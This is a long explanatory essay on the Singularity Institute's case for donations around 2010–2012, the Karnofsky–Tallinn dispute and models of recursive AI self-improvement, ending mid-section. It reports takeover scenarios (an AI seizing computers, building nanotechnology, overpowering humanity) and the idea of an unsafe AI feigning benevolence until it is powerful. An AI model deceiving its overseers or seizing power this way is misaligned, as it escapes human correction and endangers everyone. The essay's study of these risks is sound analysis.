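# Would powerful AI arrive as the Singularity Institute expected, and what does the answer mean for existential risk and for giving now?

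## The Singularity Institute and its appeal for donations

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that began in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist. Its staff believed that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable than humans, and would probably destroy humanity unless its builders had first learned how to give it the right goals. Around 2010 they used this argument to ask for donations. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked into the Institute over two years and declined to recommend it. Much of his disagreement with the Institute was about how powerful AI would arrive. A donor who doubts the Institute's answer still has to work out how much that doubt should lower their estimates of the danger and of the value of a donation.

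### Staff, size and spending

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Michael Vassar was president of the Institute from 2009 to 2012 and Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015. The Institute's budget was modest. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. They put spending at about $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000. Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half of the total.

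Four salaries totalled about $226,000: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, about $50,000 for the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. The fellows programme, which housed young researchers for a few months and paid some of them a stipend, cost about $15,000 a month. If the programme ran all year, it and the salaries made up about four-fifths of spending. These figures were rough estimates from a conversation. Willey later gave a firm figure by email for gross receipts in 2009, $631,794.

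Most of the money went to preparatory work. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his long series of online essays on rationality, into two books. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the research literature on subjects such as nutrition, which would also show outsiders that the group could reason well. Some people did work on theory, mainly on how a program could rewrite its own code repeatedly without losing its original goal. But Murray and his colleagues told Karnofsky that they were only laying the groundwork for a project to build a safe AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

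The Institute was also badly run for much of this time, by its own director's account. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, noted a theft of $118,803 and compared it with the Institute's 2009 budget of $541,080. Muehlhauser, the director, replied in the comments that the theft had happened in 2010 and that the Institute had won court judgments to recover much of the money. He also listed many things the Institute had lacked until September 2011, including a strategic plan and a working donor database. He wrote that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, but that by May 2012 he no longer did.

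From 2006 to 2012 the Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to give up its own name so that people would not confuse the two. In January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the community around the Institute was now large enough for it to turn to research, which would receive a much larger share of its funds from 2013. Donations made during the dispute therefore went in large part to building that community.

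### The case in five steps

The Institute held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) posed an existential risk. An AGI is a system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Even an excellent chess program is not an AGI unless it can also learn subjects such as medicine and engineering as well as people do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

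The Institute's own short statement of its case is MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues that now carries the charity's later name. Karnofsky wrote a summary of his own in 2012. Between them the argument comes to this:

1. There is some chance that AGI will arrive within the next 20 to 100 years.
2. It will pursue goals. It will pick whichever actions best bring about some outcome, much as a chess program picks moves that lead to a win.
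3. It will be able to overpower humanity, because it will be so much more intelligent that people cannot stop it from reshaping the world.
4. Its goals will be harmful unless someone designs them otherwise. The things humans value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could aim at, and an AI with no malice at all might still want the energy and materials that people need to live.
5. Somebody must therefore develop the theory of Friendly AI before anyone builds an AGI. Friendly AI was the Institute's name for an AI with benevolent goals that stay reliably the same as it improves itself.

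The Institute expressed much more confidence in the first step when addressing supporters than it did in the paper. In the paper, its researchers declined to forecast a date and wrote that nobody could be highly confident of AI within the next several decades. In *So You Want to Save the World*, a post for supporters, Muehlhauser wrote that machine superintelligence would decide the planet's future this century and that most people could help best by donating.

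The third step needs more support than its wording suggests. Karnofsky's summary defines AGI as a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way", which could overpower humanity almost by definition, but a machine that merely matches a good human researcher could not. The Institute argued that the weaker machine could become the stronger one through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI design and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. The first AI with humanlike research ability might in this way reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures ready.

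The same process explains why the theory had to come first. The researchers argued in MIRI's paper that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so its good behaviour in early tests would prove little. They did think a well-chosen goal would last, because an AI that wanted to be kind would avoid rewriting itself to be cruel, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The hard part was choosing the goal, since human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection alone.

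The probability of each step is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The conditional probability of catastrophe is then 20%, but the overall probability is 10%. Confusing the two makes the dispute hard to follow. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published conversation, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute, put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill us "in double digits". Karnofsky, the sceptic, later gave a figure above 90%, but this was conditional on the Institute switching on an enormously powerful AGI that it believed to be Friendly, which he did not expect to happen.

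### What donors heard

*Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (Anissimov, December 2010) announced on the Institute's behalf that Tallinn and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, would match every gift made by 20 January, up to $125,000. If donors gave the full amount, the Institute would receive $250,000 including the match, or half a year's spending. In comments on a copy of the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members read Yudkowsky closely, one reader reported giving $13,200 by cheque. Another said he had given $2,700, the whole balance of his bank account, and a student reported giving $100.

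Anissimov addressed people who wanted the greatest expected benefit to humanity for each dollar. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the comments on GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky gave the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which amounts to one expected death. He said he would pay to avert it if he trusted the numbers. This reasoning favours work on existential risk because the stakes are so large. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, calculated that cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, even counting only people already living.

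Some supporters went further and argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a gift. Philosophers call the problem with this reasoning Pascal's Mugging, because it lets anyone who promises a large enough reward extract money with almost no evidence. When Karnofsky met Murray in 2011, he and the Institute's side both rejected the argument and agreed that the Institute had to offer a real chance of making a difference.

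Beckstead's sum also doesn't measure the value of a marginal donation, which is what one more gift adds to the money an organisation already has. If a charity has funded every project it can staff, another $10,000 goes into its reserve, however much good the first $10,000 did. The Institute may have been close to that position in early 2011. A few weeks after the matching drive closed, Murray and his colleagues were asked whether substantially more funding would lead to more activity, and they told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for it. Karnofsky wrote in January 2012 that representatives had since implied they could use more funding, without explaining how.

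### The dispute from 2010 to 2012

Karnofsky briefly stated his view in the GiveWell post of June 2010, having sketched his reasons in an earlier comment. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. The argument continued that August in the comments under the post and on LessWrong. Paul Crowley, a commenter, asked how any charity that helped people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk. Ian Turner replied that a charity working to prevent extinction might cause it by mistake.

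The two conversations in 2011 narrowed the disagreement. In February Karnofsky told Murray and his colleagues that he accepted many of their most controversial premises but doubted that they had the right team or approach. In May he and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke with Tallinn by phone, and Karnofsky and Tallinn then continued by email. On the call, Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked different from what anyone expected, and that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. According to the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn differed less over computer science than over philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and over how people would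 be likely to use an AI.

Karnofsky published his essay on LessWrong in May 2012. He objected that even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous, that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI that reports its results without acting on them, and that its scenario was too specific to be likely. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, granted that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but never properly answered in writing.

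Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply. Yudkowsky responded to his point about the safer kind of AI on 12 June, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, addressed the remaining points on 10 July. With Muehlhauser's earlier comment on management, the authorised replies came to 13,940 words. Karnofsky thanked both men but did not change his position. He answered that the more broadly the Institute described its mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

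### Four questions in one

People on both sides often argued about several questions at once: whether powerful AI is coming, how it would arrive, how dangerous that path is, and whether money given now would change the result. Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed on all four, though more on some than on others. Tallinn's answers here come from Anissimov's announcement and the text by Karnofsky and Tallinn, and Karnofsky's come mainly from his essay.

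| Question | Tallinn | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Is powerful AI coming? | Yes, this century | Perhaps, but it may not be close enough to matter yet |
| By what path? | Most likely a program that improves itself | Steady growth in specialised software, with no sudden jump |
| How dangerous is the path? | Very, because nobody could reverse it | Very, if people release an untested AI that acts by itself; much less if it only reports |
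| Would money now change the result? | Yes; people should do everything they can | Probably not, and it might do harm |

Knowing how powerful AI will arrive does not settle whether it is an existential risk, and accepting the risk does not settle whether to give to the Institute. Karnofsky told Murray in 2011 that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk and that a Friendly one would be astronomically beneficial, but he still thought the Institute's work would not help. Tallinn went through all three questions in a few sentences of the matching appeal, arguing that machines would take over this century, that humanity had one shot at the transition, and that nobody could therefore overestimate the importance of the Institute's work.

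The question of how powerful AI would arrive involves more than one claim. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in days or weeks, too fast for people to react. Karnofsky pointed out to Tallinn that the Institute's work required both a hard takeoff and a particular cause for it, a computer rewriting its own source code. He argued that a sudden leap could also come without such a program, if people worked out a good enough method of prediction and ran it on fast hardware. Muehlhauser replied in 2012 that the case for concern did not depend on a hard takeoff. One reader of his reply was glad to hear this because he thought a hard takeoff fairly unlikely. He added, however, that a slower arrival would still considerably reduce what he expected a donation to the Institute to achieve.

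## The path to powerful AI that the Institute expected

The hard takeoff that Karnofsky questioned was one stage in a longer scenario, which no single text from the Institute describes in full. Yudkowsky developed the scenario over more than a decade in technical reports, blog posts and a book chapter, while colleagues restated parts of it more cautiously for academic readers. In the scenario, a program becomes far more intelligent than people through recursive self-improvement, then acquires physical power and reshapes the world according to the goals it started with.

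### Good's argument and the seed AI

The central idea came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

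Good's argument gives a reason to think that such a machine could produce a better one, but it does not show how much better or how long the work would take. If each new machine brought only half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Good also started from a machine that already outclassed everyone. MIRI's paper on catastrophic risks restates his idea with a lower threshold, at which machines are just smart enough to make themselves smarter and then spot further opportunities to do so.

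Yudkowsky called the machine at the start of this process a seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds. The entry uses "AGI" loosely, since the first version would be far below human ability. Such a program would have to understand code, including its own. Yudkowsky's early design work divided general intelligence into five levels, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. He expected artificial minds to have basic advantages over evolved ones, especially in improving themselves.

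Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how a seed AI's self-improvement would differ from a person's in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. People practise skills and accumulate knowledge, which helps them discover more. But nobody has redesigned the brain that makes those discoveries, and it is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. A seed AI could change the part of itself that makes discoveries. If it found a way to make its search for better algorithms 10% faster, it could use the faster search to look for the next improvement.

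Some descriptions of the process involve much more than code. In an example from LessWrong's *Intelligence Explosion*, an AI of nearly human ability first acquires more computers. It then develops nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of atoms) and uses it to turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer. It compares hundreds of alternative algorithms for making its decisions only after these steps, so most of the early gain comes from hardware.

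### The chain-reaction comparison

Yudkowsky compared the reinvestment of gains to nuclear fission, both in the chapter and in his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In 1942 physicists under Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and on 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team started the reaction.

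One fission leads on average to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation after it. If k is 0.9994, the whole chain contains about 1,667 fissions, which is 1/(1 − 0.9994), and then stops. If k is 1.0006, the number of fissions per generation keeps doubling about every 1,156 generations. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still uses the comparison. One of its pages, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, gives 1.0006 as the factor at which Fermi ran the pile. It also describes a hypothetical in which some unknown effect pushed k up to 1.02 before anyone could react. The reaction would then have doubled every 35 generations.

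For an AI, each improvement corresponds to a fission, and k is the number of further improvements it makes possible. The comparison shows how a tiny difference in k can separate a process that dies out from one that runs away. It also shows why slow research may be a poor guide to the speed of what follows. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The pace of that work did not indicate how fast the reaction in a large enough pile would grow.

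However, the comparison illustrates a threshold without giving any evidence that AI has one. Fermi could calculate k for his pile, but nobody had a comparable figure for a self-improving program, or knew whether k would stay above 1 once the program had found the easy improvements. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If k were 1.02 and each round took an hour, the number of improvements per round would double in a day and a half. If each round took a month, doubling would take almost three years, and people would have time to notice.

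Yudkowsky's argument for expecting the fast version was that an AI's improvements would affect one another in many ways at once, and that these effects were unlikely to combine into steady growth at a pace that suited humans. He thought the process would more probably die out or accelerate sharply. He returned to the question in a 40,000-word report in 2013. The post announcing it, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, claimed only "some initial steps" on what returns an AI could get by reinvesting its gains. By then, the Institute had been asking for donations based on this scenario for years.

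### Physical power and fixed goals

Critics often pointed out that a superintelligent program would still need some way to act on the physical world. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with replies, includes this one. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of a professor rather than of the human species. Early humans had no claws or armour to match a lion's, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day build tanks. He expected a superintelligence to find its own ways to act on the world, as humans did, helped by a superhuman ability to persuade people and plan ahead.

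Yudkowsky's main example of fast infrastructure was again nanotechnology. Its basic operations would be fast, and it could use the atoms around it to copy itself, so a small amount could soon grow into an industrial base. In the chapter, the AI obtains it within a week, which would be a very long time for a mind running on hardware much faster than human neurons, which fire about 200 times a second. After that, the AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. This is the most speculative stage of the path because it depends on both the AI and another technology that nobody had built. He allowed that some other kind of fast infrastructure might work instead.

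The AI's goals would determine what it did with its power. Yudkowsky described a powerful AI as an optimization process, meaning a system that can hit a very small target among a vast number of possibilities. He gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Likewise, people might be unable to predict any single move by a superintelligence but still able to predict that the world would end up as its goals specified.

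Yudkowsky did not think that AIs would naturally turn on their makers. In a 1999 message, he agreed emphatically with a correspondent that no machine does everything by default and then needs rules to hold it back. His chapter criticises people who go straight from what an AI could do to what it would do. He mocked this mistake by imagining someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He thought that people who predict extermination or miracle cures make the same mistake if they never ask what the AI is trying to achieve.

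The goals would also have to last. Like Gandhi with the pill, an AI would not want to change them, but it might still do so by mistake. To prevent this, Yudkowsky suggested formal proof, which engineers already used to check chips with 155 million transistors. A machine can verify a proof of ten billion steps as reliably as one of ten, so an AI might prove each rewrite safe before making it. He offered this only as one possible method and did not develop it in the chapter. An earlier version of the seed AI entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, made the stronger claim that a seed AI with a friendly goal and good enough foresight would stay safe indefinitely.

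### Five claims that can fail separately

The scenario combines five claims, and a critic can reject any of them while accepting others. The table lists the claims and the Institute's two conclusions: that powerful AI is an existential danger, and that somebody must complete the theory of Friendly AI before powerful AI arrives.

| Claim | Does the danger depend on it? | Does the need for a finished theory depend on it? |
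|---|---|---|
| Improvement accelerates | No, but it could bring the danger closer | Only as a possible cause of a sudden rise |
| The rise is sudden | No | Yes, unless an AI could hide bad goals for years |
| It happens inside one project | No | Partly, since rival AIs might contain a faulty one |
| The AI rewrites its own source code | No | Only for the part of the theory about rewriting |
| The AI is an agent that preserves its goals | It must act on goals, but they need not last | Yes |

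Recursive self-improvement can be gradual. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff in which an AGI improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because its learning algorithm needs more than the hardware can supply. Karnofsky had raised the reverse case with Tallinn, a sudden leap that did not come from a program rewriting itself.

Either kind of takeoff could happen in one place or across the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a book based on their 2008 online exchange, calls these local and global takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one small team could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He also suggested that the first AI to seize the internet's poorly defended computers might then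 defend them against other AIs.

An AI's ability to edit its own source code matters less than the Institute's early writing implies. Good's machine designed other machines and did not have to edit itself. Later writers have mostly used "recursive self-improvement" in this wider sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts an AI that builds a new system, and includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research can therefore support recursive self-improvement in this sense without supporting the path that Yudkowsky described.

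### Which claims the two conclusions need

The danger requires only that some system becomes far more capable than humanity and acts on badly chosen goals, which could happen after thirty years of steady progress at a dozen companies. When a critic complained that Yudkowsky's views rested on long chains of reasoning, he replied that the main points were simple: most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, and most would not be Friendly. He thought only the argument about recursive self-improvement came close to being complicated. Another reader objected that most possible AIs would be neither Friendly nor unfriendly. This objection challenges the one claim the danger depends on, that a powerful AI would act on its own goals rather than just answer questions, as Karnofsky's safer kind of AI would.

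Lasting goals add less to the danger than one might expect, because an AI whose goals changed at random with each rewrite would be very unlikely to end up with human values.

The case for finishing the theory first requires stronger assumptions. If AIs improved slowly and their builders could see what was going wrong, the builders could work out much of the theory by studying real systems. They would lose that opportunity if AI improved suddenly or hid bad goals while it was weak. Anna Salamon reportedly compared the Institute's task to discovering differential equations before anyone careless about safety had discovered algebra. One reader pointed out that the Institute would then have to discover the algebra too. If Friendly AI theory depends on knowing how to build an AGI, a small charity would have to learn that before the rest of the field and then work out the remaining theory.

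The claim about a single project partly explains both the Institute's fear and its hope. If one AI gets far ahead and its goals are wrong, nobody can restrain it. But Muehlhauser argued in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that a Friendly superintelligence could prevent all other existential catastrophes and secure a good future for billions of years. If many AIs had roughly equal power, one failure would be less likely to ruin everything, but one success would also achieve less.

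Goal preservation would make a wrong goal permanent, but it is also why choosing the right goal in advance would be worth the effort. If goals drifted, even a perfect choice at the start would soon stop mattering. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew whether stable goals were possible. He wrote that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist, but that there is no such proof for an agent that steadily optimises the world according to one set of preferences. He also listed the possibility that the idea of Friendly AI was incoherent. He still thought people should try, because without the attempt an unfriendly AI was almost certain.

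### How confident the staff were

The Institute's academic papers were cautious in their forecasts. Salamon and Bostrom wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011) that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" follow shortly afterwards. They expected the explosion to lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the evidence for "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it came, "a good chance" of vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. They said that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They also preferred to look for outcomes that could come about by several routes, as eyes did in evolution, and showing that one route is unlikely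 does not refute that version of the case.

In private the staff seem to have been more confident about a hard takeoff. A supporter who knew many of them said around 2010 that all the employees and volunteers he knew thought a hard takeoff much more likely, once AGI existed, than Hanson did. This is weak evidence of high confidence, because people at the time believed that Hanson's estimate was below 1%, though Hanson doubted that he had ever given that figure. The supporter also said that Yudkowsky attributed most of the expected harm from AI to a hard takeoff. The supporter himself thought a healthy 18-year-old was more likely to die from an AGI gone wrong than from cancer, and said that Yudkowsky had once given him an even higher probability. These reports are second-hand, but they suggest that the staff's views were far from the mainstream. A panel of the Association for the Advancement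 of Artificial Intelligence had reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall.

A person can also plan for a hard takeoff without expecting one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), an early design report for the Institute, has a section on "conservative" assumptions for Friendly AI. Engineers making a conservative assumption about a bridge allow for heavier traffic than they expect. A designer of Friendly AI would likewise allow for a sudden takeoff, because it leaves the least time to correct mistakes. *Why AI may not foom*, a later essay, suggests instead that if a safe hard takeoff is nearly hopeless, and a hard takeoff may be impossible anyway, it might be better to assume a soft one and spend the money on making that safe.

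Critics had trouble finding a precise version of the scenario to answer. Muehlhauser conceded in his reply to Karnofsky that the Institute's arguments were "often vague", and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and ended up with very little. One reader of *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post on the subject, objected that without quantitative predictions there was no basis for saying that the leap might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another thought that a lower limit on the rate of growth might be enough to make the case. A third accepted that events would one day move too fast for people, but took "hard takeoff" to mean a leap without warning. He wrote that if the leap began only once an AI was clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning.

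## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts asked for numbers, and economists have since supplied some. They treat AI research much like research in any other industry, where the easy improvements run out and it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same pace. Self-improvement counteracts this because better AI also does more research. Progress speeds up if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it does not.

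### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. Software at level 2 gets the same result as software at level 1 from half the computing power, or compute. Let R be the research input, counted at first in human researchers. In the standard model, which adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation, A grows at a proportional rate of

c · R^λ · A^(−β)

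The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research input rises. The constant c covers everything else that makes research productive.

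If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

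If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about seven and a half years, and by then a doubling takes six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into fifteen years. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take fourteen years, and the next one takes two years. Software keeps improving in both cases, and even the accelerating case is far slower than a hard takeoff.

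The threshold works like the multiplication factor k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as a "reproduction number" that has to exceed 1. In that paper's simplest model, as in the formula above, the general productivity of research, c, does not affect the threshold. A laboratory that doubled c would progress twice as fast, but its progress could still be fading. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that improvement is self-sustaining.

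The model simplifies by assuming that R keeps pace with A, that the exponents stay constant, and that research needs only researchers. Most disagreements about acceleration are about one of these assumptions.

### What human evolution suggests

Before anyone had estimated r, people on both sides looked to evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that human evolution showed no steep fall in the returns to intelligence. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and grew to that size within a few million years. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring bigger ones if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. Tallinn had given Karnofsky a rougher version of this argument in 2011. He found it obvious that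 intelligence was "highly explosive" because it had disrupted the planet so much in the last 100,000 years, according to Karnofsky and Tallinn.

The argument covers the range from apes to humans and provides little evidence about intelligence above the human level. Natural selection also favored traits that led to more surviving offspring, whereas r depends on the ability to design better minds, which no early human used.

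For the higher range, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's but who helped create the computer. In his philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

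Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution. He told Tallinn in May 2011 that an AGI built by copying the human method of prediction might be unable to improve on it. Evolution had developed that method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, an option an AI would not have. In June he went further, suggesting that perhaps no level of intelligence could improve on the method without massive, slow experiments, and that writing the code would be easy by comparison.

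Tallinn gave four answers. Human cognition is a very recent product of evolution, so it is unlikely to be the best possible. It also evolved from unsuitable materials, in a body with many other functions. Evolution selected for the survival of genes, not clear thinking, as people's many cognitive biases show. Finally, an AI would be a different kind of mind, able for instance to follow extremely long chains of inference, so it would probably notice easy improvements that people had missed.

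Karnofsky accepted the first two points but said the others would not help much in his scenario, because the AGI's builders would already have removed the biases and added the better hardware. He ended up seeing a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own method, and also a substantial probability that it could not do so efficiently. This was much weaker than his original claim, and he called the whole question a minor part of their disagreement.

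Trial and error has turned out to work in more fields than Karnofsky expected. He accepted that a program could learn chess this way, because programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but thought that general intelligence would require simulating the entire world. Recent systems have improved at mathematics and programming by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper notes that AI research also suits this method, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the results improve. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive. Karnofsky was still right that experiments might limit progress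 more than intelligence does, which is now the main worry about compute.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives the most systematic case against acceleration. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until AI exceeds humans by about as much as humans exceed mice. In one model he discusses, which Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. His first objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that a short burst of growth would not be enough, because rapid growth often levels off. In a well-known model published in 1960, which extrapolated the growth of the world's population, the population reaches infinity in 2026.

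His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed far more labour and capital to keep up the pace.

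These examples show that β is greater than zero, but acceleration requires only that β be less than λ. The semiconductor figures imply a high r. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research, and the amount they did had risen in line with their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated strongly. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find no matter who does the research, but he also says this may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

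His third reason is bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. His fourth is that progress eventually runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Both reasons imply that acceleration would stop at some point, but they don't show whether it would stop after a doubling or a millionfold improvement. Limits on chip manufacturing also matter less if software improves while the hardware stays the same.

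The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

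This challenges the assumption that R keeps pace with A, but the comparison depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. For self-improvement, how much more research the improved AI can do matters more than what one calls an increase in intelligence, and Thorstad's measures do not show how much more it can do.

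### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have estimated r from the history of software by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast the number of people working on them grew. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had taken over AI research. They also considered two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of compute often needed to test an improvement. They found possible ways around both, so they regarded a runaway process as possible but not certain.

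More recently, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues use this work for their main estimate. These are central estimates, each with large uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

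That result depends on more than r. In the example above, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the pace of progress would take about thirteen years to increase tenfold. For that to happen in a year and a half, progress would have to start much faster or the feedback would have to be stronger.

There are also fewer independent estimates than papers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, models the size of the acceleration in more detail, but it and the paper by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same 2024 survey of research productivity. All these estimates come from periods when humans did the research and laboratories were buying more compute every year. If part of the progress came from the extra compute, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

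### Whether research would run short of compute

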